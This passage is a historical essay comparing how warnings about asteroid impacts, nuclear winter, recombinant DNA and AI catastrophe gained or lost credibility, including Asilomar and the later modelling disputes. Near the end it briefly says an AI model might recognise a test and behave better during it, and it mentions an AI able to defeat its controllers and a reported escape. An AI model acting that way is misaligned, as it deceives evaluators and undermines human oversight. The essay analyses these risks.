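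Anyone with the data can check the odds of an asteroid impact by counting craters and asteroids. A search can also identify individual asteroids, nearly all of which astronomers can show to be harmless for the next century. The marks on Jupiter then showed people the damage an impact could do. Measurement alone had not been enough, since the estimates of 1990 were much like those of decades earlier, when hardly anyone listened. But it gave officials something to act on once they were willing. Warnings about AI lack comparable data. The break-in at Hugging Face is a precedent of a sort, but there is no long record of machines escaping control from which to calculate how often a small escape becomes a catastrophe.

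## How nuclear winter gained and lost standing

The claim that a nuclear war would make the world cold and dark has always rested on computer models, because there is no record of nuclear wars comparable to the craters that astronomers could count. Scientists announced the claim in 1983, and within a year they were defending it before Congress. Ten years later hardly anyone was working on it, although nobody had refuted it.

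### From burning cities to failed harvests

Studies of nuclear war used to concentrate on blast, radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in the journal *Ambio* that fires started by a nuclear war would also fill the air with smoke. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) treats the *Ambio* paper as the origin of the research, though Crutzen and Birks did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

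Five American researchers did. *Science* published their paper under the names Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, so people call it TTAPS. They already had suitable tools. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, Richard Turco had helped to model a haze-filled atmosphere while working on the extinction of the dinosaurs, and Brian Toon and James Pollack had studied volcanic haze with Carl Sagan. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", as Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* reported. The mechanism has six steps:

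1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities, oil stores and forests.
2. The fires produce smoke containing soot, which absorbs sunlight.
3. Hot air carries the smoke upwards. A firestorm, a mass fire that sucks in wind from every side, can push soot into the stratosphere, and sunlight may then warm the soot and lift it higher.
4. Winds spread the soot around the hemisphere. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years.
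5. Less sunlight reaches the ground, which becomes dark and cold.
6. Harvests fail, even in countries that no bomb has hit.

The main scenario used by Turco, Toon and colleagues was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union with 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, a fifth of that yield aimed at cities and industry. In this scenario, land temperatures fell to about −20 °C after a month and stayed below normal for 300 days. Physics Today gave the largest drop as about 35 °C. Even a war of 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, brought months of frost if the bombs burned the centres of 100 cities. In a companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and others declined to rule out human extinction.

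The model was one-dimensional, so it simulated heat and smoke moving only up and down a single column of air. It had no winds to carry smoke sideways and no oceans to warm the land. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) admitted this and estimated that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent. He left the correction out "to provide a small margin of safety". That is a sensible way to plan for a danger, but it made his figures more severe than his own best estimate.

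### *Parade* before *Science*

Nearly 100 scientists examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. On 30 October Sagan described them in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, and the next day a two-day public conference opened in Washington. *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account of the campaign, quotes someone who publicised the conference as saying it was well timed, because reporters had come home from the American invasion of Grenada short of news and "our story formed a kind of logical focus".

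Sagan's colleagues had reviewed the work before he publicised it, but scientists who had not been at the April meeting could not check the calculations until nearly eight weeks afterwards, by which time millions had heard the conclusion. Sagan also exaggerated the support he had. He wrote that a National Academy of Sciences panel had "come to similar conclusions", and cited a study that was still in press. The panel's report came out a year later and was more guarded.

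In the same essay, he estimated that a nuclear war could not cause a climatic catastrophe if there were fewer than roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads worldwide. The superpowers had nearly 50,000, so he concluded that they would have to scrap at least 96 per cent of them.

Critics used both the publicity and the conclusion to dismiss the work as unscientific. The weapons physicist Edward Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that nobody knew enough to say. In *Nuclear Winter Hysterics*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Palmer complained of "computer-based atmospheric catastrophes" and of people who trusted models over observation.

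The campaign probably damaged the theory's standing less than its critics implied. Crutzen and Birks's paper had appeared in a scientific journal with no such campaign behind it, yet Palmer's letter describes it as a popularised study "directed toward support of the antinuclear weapons movement". Some people would evidently have made this charge against any scientist who reached the same result. But the campaign may also have been unnecessary, since Congress had held hearings on Crutzen and Birks's work in September 1982, more than a year before nuclear winter appeared in *Parade*. The campaign fixed the most alarming version of the theory in people's minds, so any later correction looked like a retreat.

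### The numbers come down

A committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, reported in December 1984 that severe cooling was a clear possibility. It thought the uncertainties were too large for a firm forecast. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, consulted some 300 scientists and concluded in a two-volume report that hunger after a nuclear war might kill more people than the bombs. Neither review endorsed TTAPS's exact figures or gave grounds to dismiss the danger.

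Meanwhile, other researchers were correcting individual steps in the argument. In 1985 Small and Bush found that attacks on rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less fuel than earlier studies had assumed. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research made the best-known correction, using a three-dimensional model that included winds and the warmth of the oceans. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 they wrote that the theory's "global apocalyptic conclusions" could be "relegated to a vanishingly low level of probability". They put summer cooling at roughly 10 to 15 °C, less than half TTAPS's largest drop, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

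Thompson and Schneider rejected the warning of human extinction, which the public had heard first, but they still thought a nuclear autumn could cause famine. Sagan had pointed out that a temperature drop of 12 to 15 °C would wipe out American wheat and maize, and even the milder estimates threatened harvests far from the war.

Later that year Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard, attacked the theory in *The National Interest* and *The Wall Street Journal*. He objected that TTAPS had modelled a planet without geography or oceans, and he compared its many assumptions to a long run of coin tosses that all had to come up heads. The first objection was right, and three-dimensional models were already addressing it. The second confuses uncertainty with improbability. A long chain of uncertain steps widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions. Seitz's comparison would work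 if every error in the model exaggerated the cooling, but some understated it. For example, TTAPS had assumed that rain would clear smoke from the whole lower atmosphere, although the air near the top of it may be too dry for that.

Even so, nuclear winter remained a credible subject in Washington. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation all funded research on it. Congress required the Pentagon to review the science and its policy implications, then asked for the review again the following year. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985) was the Pentagon's response. Weinberger, then secretary of defence, accepted that the issue deserved study, but held that it only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which he thought required a strong deterrent. Sagan had drawn the opposite conclusion about weapons.

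### Where historians disagree

Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) describes how a new scientific specialty grew out of several older ones, then rose and fell in the politics of the Reagan years. Paul Rubinson's article in *Cold War History* compares the superpowers and shows that each government fitted the theory to what it already wanted. According to Rubinson, as cited by Scouras and colleagues, Reagan used nuclear winter to justify the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, while the Soviet government used it to argue that even a limited nuclear war would be devastating.

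Matthias Dörries, writing in the journal *Osiris* in 2011, asked instead what had drawn scientists to the subject. He found surprising similarities between people on opposing sides, and differences within the TTAPS group. He also thought the dispute had shaped later research on global warming, so his account continues past the 1980s, where Badash's largely ends.

Their accounts are relevant to an argument that continues today. Ross, also a historian, thinks scientists' opinions have divided by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have disputed them. He points out that these laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, which is the interest objection directed here at the sceptics.

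The pattern is real but has important exceptions. In 1983 scientists at Lawrence Livermore, Teller's laboratory, concluded in an internal study that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30 °C. Portside (2024) reported the finding when the document came to light. Thompson and Schneider, who did most to lower the estimates, worked at a civilian centre. Sagan thanked Teller, among others, for discussing or reviewing a draft of his *Foreign Affairs* essay. Dörries's account of divided camps fits these cases better than Ross's.

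Historians and analysts also differ over whether the theory affected policy. Ross writes that Mikhail Gorbachev took it far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it influenced the arms cuts of the late 1980s, and quote a witness who told Congress in 1984 that it had not visibly altered Soviet strategy. That testimony came before Gorbachev took power, so it does not settle the question.

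### The Kuwait prediction

In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, Sagan made a prediction that people could check. Iraqi troops were expected to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and on the ABC programme *Nightline* he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Fred Singer, a physicist who doubted nuclear winter, replied that the smoke would stay low and that rain would soon remove it.

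The Iraqi army set more than 600 wells alight, and firefighters capped the last of them in November. The sky over Kuwait turned black at midday, and temperatures around the Gulf fell by several degrees. But little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and harvests in Asia were unharmed. Singer's prediction had been much closer, and Sagan later listed his own forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

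The fires tested the third step of the mechanism under one set of conditions. They showed that smoke from burning oil wells does not necessarily rise into the stratosphere, even when it is black enough to absorb a lot of sunlight. Every later step depends on the height of the smoke, so this was a fair reason to trust Sagan's judgement less.

The Kuwaiti oil fires did not test whether a nuclear war would cool the planet, and by his own figures Sagan had no good reason to stake the theory's reputation on them. In 1983 he had put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 million tonnes of smoke, released almost at once. The burning wells gave off a few thousand tonnes of soot a day for months, and at that rate would have needed decades to produce as much. They were also separate jets of flame in a desert, whereas a firestorm is a single fire covering a large part of a city.

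The decline of the nuclear winter theory began before the Kuwait oil fires of 1991, so the fires do not explain it. Scouras and colleagues counted the comprehensive studies and policy papers on nuclear winter and found that publication had already dropped to one or two a year by 1987. Their main explanation is the end of the Cold War, but that also came in 1991, too late to account for the early drop. Their other reasons fit the early drop better. Scientists could not settle the uncertainties, politics had become mixed up with the research, and hardly any government was willing to adopt the remedies. The end of the Cold War explains why the subject then stayed quiet, with almost nothing published between 1994 and 2006.

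That silence is poor evidence about the science. Models from the early 1990s, which included the oceans, still showed land temperatures falling by an average of 10 to 20 °C.

### Smaller wars and better models

The question returned in 2007, when Toon, Turco, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) summarises the scenario as 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The cooling was far smaller than in the superpower wars modelled in 1983, but it lasted for years. Robock's group also used a modern model to simulate a large war between the United States and Russia, and got a milder but much longer winter than TTAPS had.

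| Study | War | Cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | United States and Soviet Union | Up to 35 °C, over land | Below normal for 300 days |
| Robock's group, 2007 | United States and Russia | 7 to 8 °C, global average | 4 °C remained after ten years |
| Robock's group, 2007 | India and Pakistan | 1.25 °C, global average | Years |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | India and Pakistan | Modest | A few years at most |

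The last row comes from Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos. They used the same war and the same climate model as a 2014 study by Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and another colleague, which had found cooling of up to 1.6 °C, but they found no nuclear winter. Nearly all of the difference came from how the two groups treated the fires. Reisner's group simulated a fire and found that most of its smoke stayed low, whereas Mills's group had assumed that the smoke began high in the atmosphere. Robock and Toon replied that Reisner's fire had too little fuel to represent a crowded South Asian city. Lawrence Livermore then repeated the exercise and got a result between the two, in which the smoke rose high but the climate recovered sooner than Mills had predicted.

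In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others extended the research to food supplies, estimating in *Nature Food* that famine could kill more than two billion people after a large war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures are the most widely quoted in the field and depend on the most assumptions, including that countries stop trading food. Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder, helped fund the research. Governments had funded most nuclear winter research in the 1980s, but by 2022 disarmament groups and foundations were funding much of it, which gave sceptics a new reason for suspicion.

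In 2021, Congress asked the National Academies to review the subject. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), included no new modelling and mostly declined to say whose models were better. It agreed that enough soot in the stratosphere would disrupt the climate, but found that the uncertainty grows with each step in the causal chain, and that the fires are among the least understood steps. It also criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would use all their warheads, when they would more likely use about half. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, speakers at the launch wanted less attention to extreme cases. The report mainly recommended that scientists run their models on the same inputs and compare the results.

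The United Nations is also conducting a study, its first on the subject since 1988. By UNA-UK's count, 144 countries voted for it in December 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* records that Britain, France and Russia voted against, the United States abstained and China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour. The 21 members named in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* include Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked on the 2007 studies, and Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, so the panel, like the International AI Safety Report, has people from both sides of the dispute. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, described the work as still under way in November 2026. The panel is due to report in 2027.

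### When a model has a political conclusion

Sagan wrote in 1983 that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than other claims. Huw Price, writing about AI, put the heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss a possible catastrophe. These views are compatible if Price is talking about whether to investigate a danger and Sagan about whether to announce it as a finding. The very thin evidence for nuclear winter in 1983 was enough to justify investigating it, but not yet enough to justify setting a target for the number of warheads.

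The reliance of nuclear winter research on models was less of a handicap than Palmer supposed. Because each group had set out its steps, Robock and Reisner could trace their disagreement about the fate of billions of people to how high smoke rises above a burning city. Other scientists can study that question without taking a position on disarmament.

The political conclusion did more damage, partly because people treated it as a result of the model, which Weinberger's report shows it was not. How much a country should risk for deterrence can't be settled with a climate model, but people who disliked Sagan's answer found it easier to attack his claims about smoke. Supporters of disarmament, in turn, were tempted to defend the worst case because it gave them the strongest argument.

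That temptation remains. Masao Tomonaga, a physician who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and is now the UN panel's deputy chair, told reporters that its members hoped to influence nuclear states by showing "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". The panel had barely begun its work when Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reported the remark. If the panel's report describes anything short of annihilation, the governments that voted against the study will be able to quote him against it.

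## How recombinant DNA went from feared to routine

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 could test much of what they feared with bacteria and mice, whereas nobody could start a nuclear war to measure how high the smoke would rise. They had also developed the technique themselves, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders. Less than eight months after their warning, the American government adopted safety rules they had written.

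### A gene in the wrong bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In 1972 a laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, discovered that the cut leaves "sticky" ends, which cling to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can use these ends to join a toad gene, for example, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. If the researcher puts the combined plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the bacteria copy the toad gene as they multiply.

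Mertz had described a more alarming plan at a summer course in 1971, when she and Berg intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacterium lives in people. For his fear to come true, four things had to happen:

1. Bacteria carrying a dangerous gene leave the laboratory. This was easy to imagine when, as Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls, researchers still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.
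2. The bacteria survive in somebody's gut, or pass the gene to other bacteria that do.
3. The gene works there, for example by producing a toxin or a tumour virus.
4. The altered bacteria spread to other people.

Berg at first dismissed the objection, but he asked other scientists about it and postponed the experiment that autumn.

### The pause and the meeting

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join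 DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The paper admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Good had almost as much evidence for his intelligence explosion in 1965 as Berg had for his warning, but nobody stopped work because of it. Everyone observed Berg's request, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg and the ten others who signed it, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, were asking colleagues to give up experiments that some of the signers wanted to do themselves. They also named the experiments exactly and promised a meeting to decide what to do next. Their motives were partly self-interested. Cohen reportedly threatened to write his own letter because he feared that a committee without plasmid experts would restrict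 his field, and Berg then invited him to sign.

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the roughly 150 guests, nearly all of them scientists. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they published nothing about the meeting until it ended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported the meeting's conclusion that most work should resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk.

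| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the bacteria more harmful | No sucking up cultures by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
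| High | Work that could create a severe danger to the public | Air locks, showers, treated waste, and bacteria rigorously tested for weakness |

They ruled out some experiments for the time being, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous germs. The most original idea was to use weakened bacteria. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, urged his colleagues to breed strains that could not survive outside the lab, so that safety would not depend entirely on walls and careful technicians.

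Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the statement in the final show of hands. The next day, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in June 1976.

### What the organisers left out

*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts an earlier discussion at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where about eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should engineer genes at all. According to the journalist John Lear, Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards but could not get a word in. At Asilomar, he and his fellow organisers set the agenda and limited it to health hazards.

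David Baltimore opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and saying the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group still wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons. The organisers dropped the passage because participants disagreed about whether it infringed freedom of inquiry. The Biological Weapons Convention, which already covered such weapons, came into force a month later, but Baltimore seems to have learned of its scope only when an American arms control official telephoned him. The Soviet Union had by then begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

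Commerce was also missing from the agenda. Yi (2025) shows in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew about the effort. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976.

On the third day, Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, used an open letter to raise the ethical questions that the organisers had excluded. The group did not think molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not discuss the letter, and Brenner later said that most people threw it away. Jonathan Beckwith, who had helped to write it, had been invited but did not come. Another member, Jonathan King, thought it would have been a trap to be the "one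 left guy at a conference of a hundred and fifty people". These critics were molecular biologists too, and Beckwith had led the team that first isolated a gene, but their expertise did not get them a hearing on the ethical questions.

This is a good example of Gieryn's third occasion for boundary-work, the protection of autonomy. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's later recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". On the last evening, lawyers told the participants that they might be liable for accidents and that the secretary of labor might write their rules. Fredrickson says this made them more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. Unlike the scientists in Gieryn's account, who blamed outsiders for the consequences of their work, they accepted responsibility for accidents,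 which they knew how to prevent. They left the deliberate uses of their technique for others to deal with.

The narrow agenda was practical, because the participants would probably have agreed on nothing if they had also tried to settle weapons, patents and eugenics in three and a half days. But it also made it easy for people to assume afterwards that accidents were the only risk worth worrying about.

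### Cambridge holds a hearing

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised hearing the same day on whether to ban the research. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the research. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tells Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room do not understand their abbreviations.

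At a second hearing in July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed the two strictest kinds of laboratory, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also set up a review board, and later extended the halt by three months. The city manager refused to fill the board with advocates from both sides, as the City of Cambridge (1976) records, and it was made up of citizens instead. They recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules and some additional local ones. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposed ban and made the board's recommendations law. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the vote was unanimous because even the mayor gave in.

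The public debate that Berg had feared delayed some experiments at two universities for about seven months and reached conclusions close to Asilomar's. This was only one city, and its citizens started from rules that scientists had written, but it is evidence against the assumption that laypeople would have crippled the science if they had been let into the debate. The hearing has since become a source of local pride. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reported that actors restaged it in the same room in June 2026.

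### What the tests found

Biologists could study each link in the feared chain separately. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, fed K-12 to people, then checked whether the bacteria had survived and whether plasmids had moved into other gut bacteria. They concluded that the risk of such transfers was low.

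In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. They agreed that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not make it cause an epidemic, because causing disease takes many genes working together and K-12 had lost the ability to compete in the gut. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to the NIH with this conclusion on 14 July, and ten days later *The New York Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium with an unmodified animal gene usually can't make the protein.

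Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH tested something close to the original fear. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, because it infects mice so easily that even a small leak of working virus would show. They put its complete DNA into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and checked the mice for infection. The live bacteria infected none of them. Some preparations containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics pointed to that exception as a new route of infection, while most virologists thought the experiments showed that the bacteria were safer to handle than polyoma.

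The NIH released its first substantial relaxation of the rules in December 1978. By about 1982, few federal controls remained, and researchers' own institutions handled most of the supervision that was left.

### Evidence or interests?

The simplest explanation is that biologists were ignorant and cautious in 1974, then relaxed as they learned more. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for the guidelines, tells a version of this story. The historian Susan Wright rejects it in *Molecular Politics* (1994). Her separate essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), attributes the outcome to "the exertion of social interests", chiefly those of governments, companies and scientists, and not to the solution of technical problems.

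The order of events gives her some support. Anderson and Smith presented their evidence on the first day at Asilomar, and it had little effect. Similar reasoning at Falmouth two years later helped to end the alarm. Fredrickson attributes the difference to the participants at Asilomar having no time to absorb the evidence. But by 1977 Congress was also debating laws to control the research, which gave biologists a strong reason to publicise reassuring results. Martin and Rowe published their mouse experiments in 1979, after the NIH had begun to relax its rules, so the published results cannot explain that decision, although officials may have heard about them earlier. Watson had called for an end to the pause while still at Asilomar. Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months, and very little had. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional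 response", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

Wright's comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. Britain gave trade unions seats on its advisory group. Its policy differed from the American one from 1976 to 1978, though scientists in both countries read the same journals. The two policies converged once both governments began to worry about losing a new industry to competitors.

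Interests explain the beginning of the story much less well. In 1974 scientists had every reason to want freedom from rules, and Stanford was about to seek its patent, yet the scientists imposed rules on themselves. Interests also cannot explain why the alarm about K-12 has never returned. Laboratories have since done enormous numbers of such experiments, and an epidemic would have been hard to hide. Evidence therefore better explains why people stopped fearing one kind of accident, while Wright's account better explains how fast the change came and how far it went. A test on K-12 provides no evidence about other organisms, factories that grow bacteria in huge tanks, or weapons.

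Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), was more concerned with who had taken part. He criticised Asilomar for its choice of participants, its unclear way of reaching decisions and its handling of dissent, and suggested inviting specialists in infectious disease and groups concerned with workers' health. Anderson had complained about the choice of participants at the meeting itself, when he asked one panel who had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and the members sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Krimsky conceded that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues. His criticism helps explain why the experts on gut infection made their main contribution in 1977 rather than 1975.

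Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that people remember Asilomar less for its rules than as a model of scientists governing themselves, and that this model gives them autonomy at first but breeds distrust later. The distrust is real, but it has many other possible causes, and Cambridge fits his argument poorly. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a study of the Boston area's biotechnology industry, found that local laws on recombinant DNA multiplied even as fear of it receded, because companies and their investors liked the predictability of outside regulation, which made investing feel safer.

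### Mirror life and the anniversary

Biologists followed the same pattern in December 2024, when 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues not to create "mirror life". The molecules of living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life uses the same set, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards such a cell and gave the project up.

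As in 1974, the warning about mirror bacteria was credible because it came from people who could have done the work. But Adamala's co-authors included immunologists, ecologists and security specialists from the start, which is roughly what Krimsky had wanted. They also gave the warning when they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and nobody had a laboratory or a patent that depended on one.

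Two months later, about 300 people from six continents spent four days at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with AI.

### Why AI researchers went to Asilomar

The 1975 Asilomar conference offered AI researchers a flattering precedent, in which a profession notices a danger early, deals with it responsibly and keeps its freedom. The AAAI's panel on the long-term future of AI met at Asilomar in 2009 and used the setting mainly to reassure people. People who feared catastrophe were also interested in the precedent, and Grace, who later ran the surveys of AI researchers, wrote a case study of the 1975 conference for MIRI.

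In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second large conference at the same site. Participants voted on a list of proposals, and the institute published the 23 with at least 90 per cent support as the Asilomar AI Principles. One calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. The profession's leaders, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, signed the principles and so endorsed in writing a concern that the open letter of 2015 had left out.

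The principles are almost the reverse of the 1975 statement. They cover what Berg's committee left out, with clauses against an arms race in autonomous weapons and in favour of sharing the wealth that AI creates, but they name no experiment to postpone and no precaution that a laboratory must take. The AI researchers borrowed the name of a meeting known for stopping work, but none of them stopped their own. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but the endorsement was not binding.

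The controls on recombinant DNA would have been difficult to copy for AI. In 1975 universities did most of the recombinant DNA research, and the NIH could make its rules a condition of its grants. No public body has similar control over AI companies, which pay for their own research and own the models. Even the NIH's control was weak where money was at stake. Its rules did not bind private companies, and Yi notes that university researchers in San Francisco broke them during the race to clone the gene for insulin. The number of people involved also matters. Eleven scientists signed the 1974 call for a moratorium, and they included many of the people able to do the experiments, while Anthropic's training delay in 2026 bound only Anthropic.

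The more serious difference is that AI is harder to test. Researchers could feed K-12 to a mouse for very little money, and the result held for every laboratory that used K-12. An AI model, unlike a bacterium, might recognise a test and behave better during it. Each new model is also a different and usually more capable system, so a reassuring result can be out of date within months. Martin and Rowe could also use mice and a mouse virus in place of people and a human disease. Nobody has found an equally convincing substitute for an AI able to defeat everyone who tries to control it, and building the real one to test it would mean taking the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

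## Which explanations of the changes survive comparison

No experiment can show whether governments would still have met at Bletchley in 2023 without ChatGPT, whereas biologists could settle much of the argument about recombinant DNA with experiments on mice. To explain why a warning gained or lost standing, researchers have to compare cases and say in advance what they would expect to see if each explanation were true.

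### Seven explanations and their predictions

- **Stronger evidence or capability.** Specialists learn something that makes the danger look more likely. They should change their minds first, soon after the discovery, and other audiences should follow them.
- **A focusing event.** Something sudden and visible happens. The press and the public should react within days and governments within months, while specialists, who knew about the danger already, should hardly move.
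- **Respected converts.** An eminent person who had ignored the danger, or whose own work creates it, begins to warn about it. The press should react first, as soon as the person speaks.
- **Money and institutions.** Donors pay people to study the danger. Young researchers should move first, and the effect should take years.
- **Interests.** A powerful group gains from the warning, or loses by it. Standing should change when the stakes change, even if the evidence stays the same, and the group's political allies should move first.
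- **A remedy that officials can adopt.** Somebody proposes a response that a government can afford and carry out. Governments should move first, soon after the proposal, whatever specialists think.
- **Preparation by fiction.** Novels and films make the danger easy to imagine. The public should move first, over decades, and scientists last.

Several of these could be true together. They still differ enough in their timing for the record to count against some of them.

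### Two tests

One test that political scientists use to trace the causes of single events is the hoop test, which checks for something that must be true if an explanation is right. For example, a murderer must have been in town on the night of the murder, so the police can rule out a suspect who was abroad. Being in town is only weak evidence of guilt, because thousands of other people were there too.

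A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that only one explanation predicts, such as a suspect standing over the body with the weapon. Finding such evidence nearly settles the case, but its absence means little because most murderers leave the scene.

The most common test an explanation must pass is timing. The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 cannot have caused the decline of nuclear winter research, because publication had already dropped by 1987. Evidence strong enough to confirm an explanation is rare in this history. A 2015 statement by Bart Selman comes close, because he worked in the field and was explaining his colleagues' views. He said AI researchers had grown more concerned mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

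### Four risks compared

The marks below describe the years when each warning was gaining credibility: roughly 1980 to 1998 for asteroids, 1982 to 1984 for nuclear winter, 1973 to 1975 for recombinant DNA, and since 2012 for AI. "Disputed" means that the factor was weak or badly timed, or that people who have studied the case disagree about its role.

| Factor | Asteroid impact | Nuclear winter | Recombinant DNA | AI catastrophe |
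|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence or capability | Present | Disputed | Present | Present |
| Focusing event | Present | Absent | Absent | Disputed |
| Respected converts | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Money and institutions beforehand | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Present |
| Interests | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Disputed |
| Remedy that officials can adopt | Present | Absent | Present | Disputed |
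| Preparation by fiction | Present | Disputed | Present | Present |
| *What happened to the warning* | *Rose slowly and held* | *Rose fast, then faded without a refutation* | *Rose fast, then fell as tests came in* | *Rose, dipped and rose again* |

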